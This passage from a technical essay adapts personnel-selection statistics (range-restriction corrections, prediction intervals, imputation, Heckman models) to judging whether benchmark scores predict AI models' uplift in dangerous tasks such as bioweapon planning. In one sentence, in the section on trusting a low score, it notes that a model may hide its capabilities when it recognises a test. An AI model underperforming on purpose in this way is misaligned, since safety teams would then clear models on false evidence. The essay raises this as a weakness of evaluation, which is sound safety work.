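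Leaving a correlation uncorrected is usually the cautious choice for a developer who wants to rely on a benchmark, because it makes the benchmark look worse. For the same reason, it favors a critic who wants to discard the benchmark. Anyone who calls the uncorrected figure conservative should say which claim it is meant to support.

AI developers have an advantage over employers because they can still test models that were left out of a study. Psychologists borrowed restriction ratios because nobody had tested the applicants, and by the time of the study it was too late to test them. Sackett and colleagues suggest giving the test to a group of current applicants during a concurrent study without using their scores to hire anyone, a remedy they had not seen discussed anywhere. The AI equivalent is to run the benchmark on models that are not in the uplift trials. Once an analyst has fixed the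 reference population, they can calculate the ratio instead of borrowing one. The exceptions are models that developers withdrew before the benchmark existed and models that outsiders can't use.

Oh and colleagues end by calling for large public collections of applicants' scores. Public leaderboards already go some way towards this for AI models.

In hiring too, researchers who can measure the ratio U from an applicant file must still decide which population to measure. Boone and Lewis (1979), in *The Selection of Air Traffic Control Specialists*, imagined two companies that hire equally able people for the same job. One advertises broadly and tests everyone who is interested, while the other lists strict requirements and attracts a narrower group. If the correlation among the people hired is 0.10 at both, Case II raises it to about 0.29 at the first company, where U is 3, and to 0.15 at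 the second, where U is 1.5.

The table sets out the conditions that made corrections more trustworthy in hiring and whether AI anchor studies meet them.

| Condition | Personnel selection | AI anchor studies |
|---|---|---|
| A measured restriction ratio | Met in predictive studies that report the applicants' scores, but rarely in concurrent ones | Met for most models, once the analyst has fixed the population |
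| A known selection rule | Met in some military selection and in simulations, rarely elsewhere | Rarely met, because teams combine scores, release dates and judgement without recording how |
| A defined population | Usually the applicants, though recruitment affects who applies | Not met until the analyst chooses a pool and defends the choice |
| Many cases | Over 14,000 people in Held and Foley's strictest selection, and hundreds of studies in some meta-analyses | Not met, since the largest named group with comparable results has three models |
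| A straight-line relation | Close enough for corrections to help in most tests with complete data | Doubtful, because uplift probably has a floor and a ceiling |

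## Estimating validity and judging one model without the correction

AI anchor studies rarely meet the conditions that make a corrected correlation trustworthy, but a developer can judge a single model without one. To make an inability argument, the developer predicts the model's outcome from its proxy score and calculates an upper limit that allows for the uncertainty in the prediction. The argument succeeds if the upper limit is below the level of uplift that would cause concern.

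Even if researchers knew the correlation exactly, they could not calculate this limit from it alone. A correlation has no units, so to predict uplift from it, they would also need the mean and standard deviation of uplift across the reference population, which nobody knows. The regression line through the anchors gives predictions in units of uplift, and it needs no correction for range restriction if researchers chose the anchors by their proxy scores.

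### The prediction interval for one model

The predicted outcome is a + bx₀, where x₀ is the new model's score. The upper limit exceeds the prediction by

margin = t × s_e × √[1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / ((n − 1)s_x²)]

where x̄ and s_x are the mean and standard deviation of the anchors' scores. The residual standard deviation, s_e, measures the anchors' scatter around the line. The multiplier t allows for estimating s_e from few models. It is 2.35 for five anchors and a one-sided 95% limit. One side is enough because only more uplift than predicted would undermine the argument.

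Under the square root, the 1 accounts for the new model's own deviation from the line, and 1/n for the uncertainty about the line's height at the anchors' mean. The last term reflects the uncertainty about the slope, which matters more the further the new model is from the anchors.

Suppose five anchors' scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the new model scores 10 points below their mean. The last term is 100 / (4 × 4) = 6.25, so the margin is 2.35 × √7.45, or 6.4 residual standard deviations. In the invented trials on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a drop of 10 points lowers the expected uplift by about 1.6 residual standard deviations, so the upper limit is 4.8 residual standard deviations above the anchors' average uplift. A much weaker model would not plausibly help people that much more, but these five trials can't rule it out.

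If the anchors' standard deviation were 6.7 points, the last term would fall to 0.56 and the margin to 3.1. Anchors that score 148, 148, 150, 152 and 152 have a standard deviation of 2, and replacing just one of the 148s with a model that scores 136 raises it to 6.7. But that one weak model would largely determine the line. Replacing both 148s with models that score 138 and 141 gives nearly the same spread and relies less heavily on one trial.

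The table gives the margin, in residual standard deviations, for a model 10 points below the anchors' mean.

| Number of anchors | Standard deviation of 2 points | 4 points | 6.7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23.5 | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| 5 | 6.4 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Five anchors with a wide spread give a smaller margin than ten with a narrow spread. Adding anchors cannot reduce the margin below about 1.6, because the new model has its own scatter.

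The data from the three Claude models in the first worked example are real, but they support almost no conclusion about a weak model. For a model that scores 0.10 on the VCT, the line predicts an average of 13.4 critical failures, with a margin of 26, compared with an average of 5.5 for the three anchors. Because fewer failures mean better performance, the cautious limit is the lower one. It is below zero, so the data can't rule out that people working with this model would make no critical failures.

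The formula assumes independent anchors, a straight-line relationship and normally distributed scatter of constant size. A floor or ceiling in uplift, or selection on something other than the proxy, would make the limit wrong in ways the margin doesn't cover. The interval is for the result of another trial, so its margin of 6.4 includes that trial's noise. Even if all the scatter came from chance in the trials, the margin for the model's actual uplift would still be 6.0.

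Developers must also decide how strict the limit should be. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. Applying that level to the claim that a model is safe would raise the margin for five narrow anchors from 6.4 to 15.9. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, prefer a level of 0.05 with at least 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They also want researchers to test whether an effect is within limits set in advance, instead of reporting "no significant difference". A one-sided prediction limit applies the same principle to a model that has not been tested in a trial.

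Vaccaro and colleagues also propose forecasting uplift by regression. They would fit uplift to several benchmark scores, estimate it for each minor new version, and run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose forecast crosses a threshold. This is sensible, but the forecast's upper limit should trigger the trial, since an uncertain slope alone can make a forecast low. Using several benchmarks also makes the limit less precise when anchors are few. With five anchors, t rises from 2.35 for one benchmark to 2.92 for two and 6.31 for three.

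Their list of published trials suggests the scatter could be large. For drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, it gives an uplift ratio (performance with the model divided by performance without it) of 2.1 from the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later card for the Claude 4 models gives 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. The results of two trials of what appears to be the same model thus differ by 0.6, compared with a difference of 1.0 between two generations of models within one trial.

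### Dismissing a warning and trusting a low score

A validity estimate that is too low can lead a safety team to ignore a rising score. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, describe a similar mistake in medical admissions, where researchers often report the uncorrected correlation among admitted students and conclude that a test has little value. The psychologist Cyril Burt had already called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks those who got in.

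Suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.30 with uplift among a company's five anchors, and the company's next model scores 10 points above their mean. The regression line predicts that the new model will provide 1.6 residual standard deviations more uplift than the average anchor, with an upper limit of 8.0, which is a good reason to run a trial. A team that had dismissed the benchmark because of the 0.30 correlation would see no cause for concern.

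A corrected estimate that is too high can make a weak model look safer than it is. In the earlier example with an S-curve, Case II gave a correlation of 0.96 when the actual correlation was 0.61. Consider a model that scores two standard deviations below its population's average. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed, a correlation of 0.96 would put the one-sided 95% upper limit for its uplift at 1.5 standard deviations below average. With 0.61, the limit would be slightly above average. The developer would claim that the model gives much less uplift than most models, when it could give about as much as the average one.

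The model's own score can also be too low. SecureBio notes that benchmark scores are typically lower bounds on capability, because better tools, prompts or extra training can raise them. A model may also hide what it can do if it recognises a test. The prediction interval does not account for these errors, so developers should calculate the limit at the highest score anyone has obtained from the model, and put similar effort into obtaining the anchors' scores.

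### Treating untested models as missing data

The models without trials can also be seen as cases with missing outcomes. *A Comparison of Three Approaches* (Pfaffel, Schober and Spiel, 2016) compares two missing-data methods with Thorndike's formulas.

The first is maximum likelihood. The analyst assumes a joint distribution, usually normal, for the proxy, the outcome and any recorded selection variable. A program searches for the averages, standard deviations and correlations that make the observed data most probable, including the proxy scores of the untested models. One common algorithm, expectation maximisation (EM), fills in the expected outcomes, allowing for scatter, then re-estimates the correlations, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

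The second, multiple imputation, creates several complete data sets:

1. Fit a regression to the anchors and draw a plausible line and amount of scatter, given the uncertainty about both.
2. Use them to draw an outcome for every untested model, with random scatter so that the outcomes don't all lie on the line.
3. Repeat until there are about 20 complete data sets, and calculate the correlation in each.
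4. Average the correlations on Fisher's scale. Their variance combines the usual sampling variance with the variance between data sets.

With many more data sets, the outcomes drawn for a single untested model also give a prediction interval for it.

Both methods assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among models with the same recorded variables, uplift does not affect which ones researchers tested. The assumption holds if researchers chose models by proxy score or release date and the analyst includes those variables, but it fails if they relied on an expert's unrecorded hunch about uplift that was partly correct.

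In simulations with 500 applicants, both methods were as accurate as Case II under direct selection and more precise than Case III under indirect selection. When outcomes were known for only 10% of applicants, the errors under indirect selection had a standard deviation of about 0.13 with either method and 0.17 with Thorndike's Case III. Pfaffel and colleagues nevertheless advise against correcting for range restriction when fewer than 30% have known outcomes. Epoch AI's table has 58 models from 2026, so five anchors would be 9% of that pool.

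Pfaffel and Spiel (2016), in *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation*, tried imputation on samples closer in size to an anchor study. With outcomes for only the top 10 of 50 applicants, the typical error in the corrected correlation was about 0.5. The method's standard errors averaged only about 0.35, so its confidence intervals would be too narrow. With pass-or-fail outcomes, when 80% of all applicants would have succeeded, at least 80% of the samples of ten were unusable because too few people in them had failed or too few had passed. Pfaffel and Spiel call it naive to think any correction makes it possible to assess validity from a small number of people.

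Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers that checked the EM algorithm against real outcomes. The researchers let people who had failed the theory test take the practical test as well, so they could calculate the correlation for the full group. They then removed part of the data, and EM recovered the true validity well. The same check for uplift would require trials of weak models, and the results of those trials would be more useful than imputed ones.

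### Heckman's selection model

If researchers chose anchors partly because they rightly suspected high uplift, the outcomes are not missing at random. The economist James Heckman developed a method for such cases in the 1970s, for problems such as estimating wages, which economists can observe only for people who have jobs. Applied to AI models, it has two equations:

outcome = a + b × proxy + e

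tendency to be tested = c + d × proxy + g × z + v

Researchers test a model if its tendency is above zero. The terms e and v stand for everything else that affects uplift and selection. If they are correlated, the tested models are unusual for their scores. When both are normally distributed, a tested model's outcome lies above the line on average by

correlation of e and v × s_e × λ

where λ (the inverse Mills ratio) is larger for models that were less likely to be in the trial. With a correlation of 0.5, a tested model that had a 50% chance of selection lies 0.40 residual standard deviations above the line on average, and one that had a 10% chance lies 0.88 above it. Low-scoring anchors usually have the larger λ, which is why the observed slope is too flat.

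To correct the slope, the analyst first uses all the models, tested or not, to estimate each one's chance of selection. This gives a value of λ for every anchor. The analyst then regresses the anchors' outcomes on the proxy and λ together, and the coefficient on the proxy estimates the corrected slope.

The method depends heavily on the assumption of normal distributions, and in practice it also needs a variable, z, that affects selection but has no direct effect on uplift. Whether a developer gave the researchers free access might qualify. Release date probably wouldn't, because newer models may be more helpful in ways the proxy doesn't measure. Without z, λ depends only on the proxy score and is almost a linear function of it over a narrow range, so the regression can't separate their effects. Even with z, five anchors would leave only two degrees of freedom for estimating the scatter.

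### A sensitivity table

When the selection rule is unknown, an analyst can calculate the corrected correlation under several rules and report all the results. Case III is easier to use for this in terms of q, the selection variable's correlation with the outcome divided by its correlation with the proxy, both among the anchors:

ρ = u(r + qM) / √(1 + q²M), where M = 1/u² − 1

Here u is the restriction ratio of the proxy. If researchers selected on the proxy itself, q equals r and the formula reduces to Case II. The table uses a correlation of 0.30 among the anchors.

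| What researchers selected on | u = 0.7 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proxy score (q = 0.30) | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| A variable as strongly related to uplift as to the proxy (q = 1) | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| A variable related to the proxy but not to uplift (q = 0) | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| A variable half as strongly related to uplift, in the opposite direction (q = −0.5) | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.76 |

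The same trials are compatible with any value from −0.76 to 0.94, even before allowing for sampling error. The last row could apply if developers strengthened safeguards faster than capability rose. An analyst can drop a row only with evidence about how the researchers chose their models, such as ratings recorded before the trial.

None of these methods makes up for the lack of weak anchors. Maximum likelihood and imputation fill in the weak models' outcomes from a line fitted to strong models. Heckman's model adjusts the slope but also extends the line, and the sensitivity table varies the selection rule but keeps the relationship linear. If uplift fell to zero just below the weakest anchor, or stayed high far below it, none of these methods would detect it.

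### Adding weaker models to an anchor study

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests of persuasiveness and ran them on the same fifteen models. The models were deliberately chosen to span a wide range of capability, from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study followed Perlitz and colleagues' advice to use at least ten models, but even with fifteen, the standard error of a rank correlation near zero is about 0.27.

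Across the eight tests that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation between two tests was 0.25. It was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Most of the tests ranked the smallest models near the bottom but disagreed about the order above them.

Range restriction probably explains part of this, but refusals matter too. In a test where models had to convince a partner of a false claim, more capable models tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.57. Many of them corrected the claim instead of defending it. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of its texts, but when it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across models. An inability argument based on its overall score would have been wrong, because the model was often unwilling rather than unable to defend the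 claim. Adding weak models would not have prevented this mistake, because the fitted line would have sloped the wrong way. Researchers can avoid it by testing models without safeguards, or at least counting refusals separately.

Another language model played the person to be persuaded in these tests, which made them cheap but means they are not an anchor study. A human trial of fifteen models would be far too expensive, but a team that can afford five groups doesn't have to fill them all with frontier models. Weaker models are most useful if they score close to the models the developer wants to clear. At the anchors' mean, the margin for five anchors is only 2.6 residual standard deviations, whatever their spread. However, including weaker models would leave fewer participants to work with the frontier models, which safety teams worry about most.

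A developer can sometimes judge a model without estimating a slope. If a strong model provided little uplift, the developer can infer that a weaker one will also provide little, assuming only that uplift doesn't rise as capability falls. Vaccaro and colleagues give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would matter for safety. Hong and colleagues' upper limit for a typical laboratory task is well below that, at 2.62, but effects can multiply over several tasks, and two in a row at the upper limit would give a ratio of 6.9. The inference would also cover few new models, since almost all the 2026 models in Epoch AI's table outscore at least one model in Hong and colleagues' trial.

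### Why a fixed minimum correlation fails

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a minimum validity for safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. In the main text, they suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. In the appendix, they recommend a minimum correlation of 0.25, citing Jacob Cohen's textbook on statistical power. The appendix standard is much weaker, because a correlation of 0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variance.

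The correlation in the appendix is across pairs of tasks. Researchers would measure uplift on the safe task and the dangerous task in each of many pairs, then correlate the two sets of results. A benchmark's validity coefficient is a correlation across models, so the 0.25 doesn't apply to it.

The framework then uses the similarity of two tasks to predict whether the pair would reach the minimum. In its worked example, a similarity of 0.78 gives a probability of 88%. The coefficients are only illustrative, but they would give 68% even for a similarity of zero. A single pair also provides only two numbers, so calculating its correlation would require results from several models or groups of people, and their range would affect the correlation.

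Any fixed cut-off has this problem. In the invented trials on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation would reach a cut-off of 0.25 only if the anchors' scores had a standard deviation of at least about 1.6 points. Small samples make the cut-off even less useful. If scores and outcomes were normally distributed, a worthless proxy would reach 0.25 by chance in about a quarter of studies with ten models and a third of studies with five.

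A higher cut-off would still favour the wrong studies. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a model 10 points below the anchors' mean provides less uplift than the average anchor. With five anchors, the correlation among them must be at least 0.83 if their standard deviation is 2 points and at least 0.92 if it is 6.7, although a slope half as steep would be enough in the second case. A more useful standard would set the highest acceptable upper limit for uplift, in the outcome's own units, before the trial begins.

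### What to report

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* already covers the trials themselves. It calls for fixed model versions, a clear statement of which people, tasks and models the results apply to, and effect sizes with confidence intervals. Researchers who use a proxy to judge models without trials should also report:

- each anchor's proxy score, outcome and standard error, with its safeguards and refusals
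- which models they considered as anchors, and why they chose the ones they did
- the reference population and its closing date, with the standard deviation of the proxy there and among the anchors
- the uncorrected correlation with its interval, next to any corrected one
- the slope, intercept and residual standard deviation in the outcome's units
- the new model's score, its distance from the anchors' mean, its predicted outcome and the one-sided limit
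- the level of uplift that would cause concern, and when they set it
- how the results change under other selection rules, and when they leave out each anchor in turn
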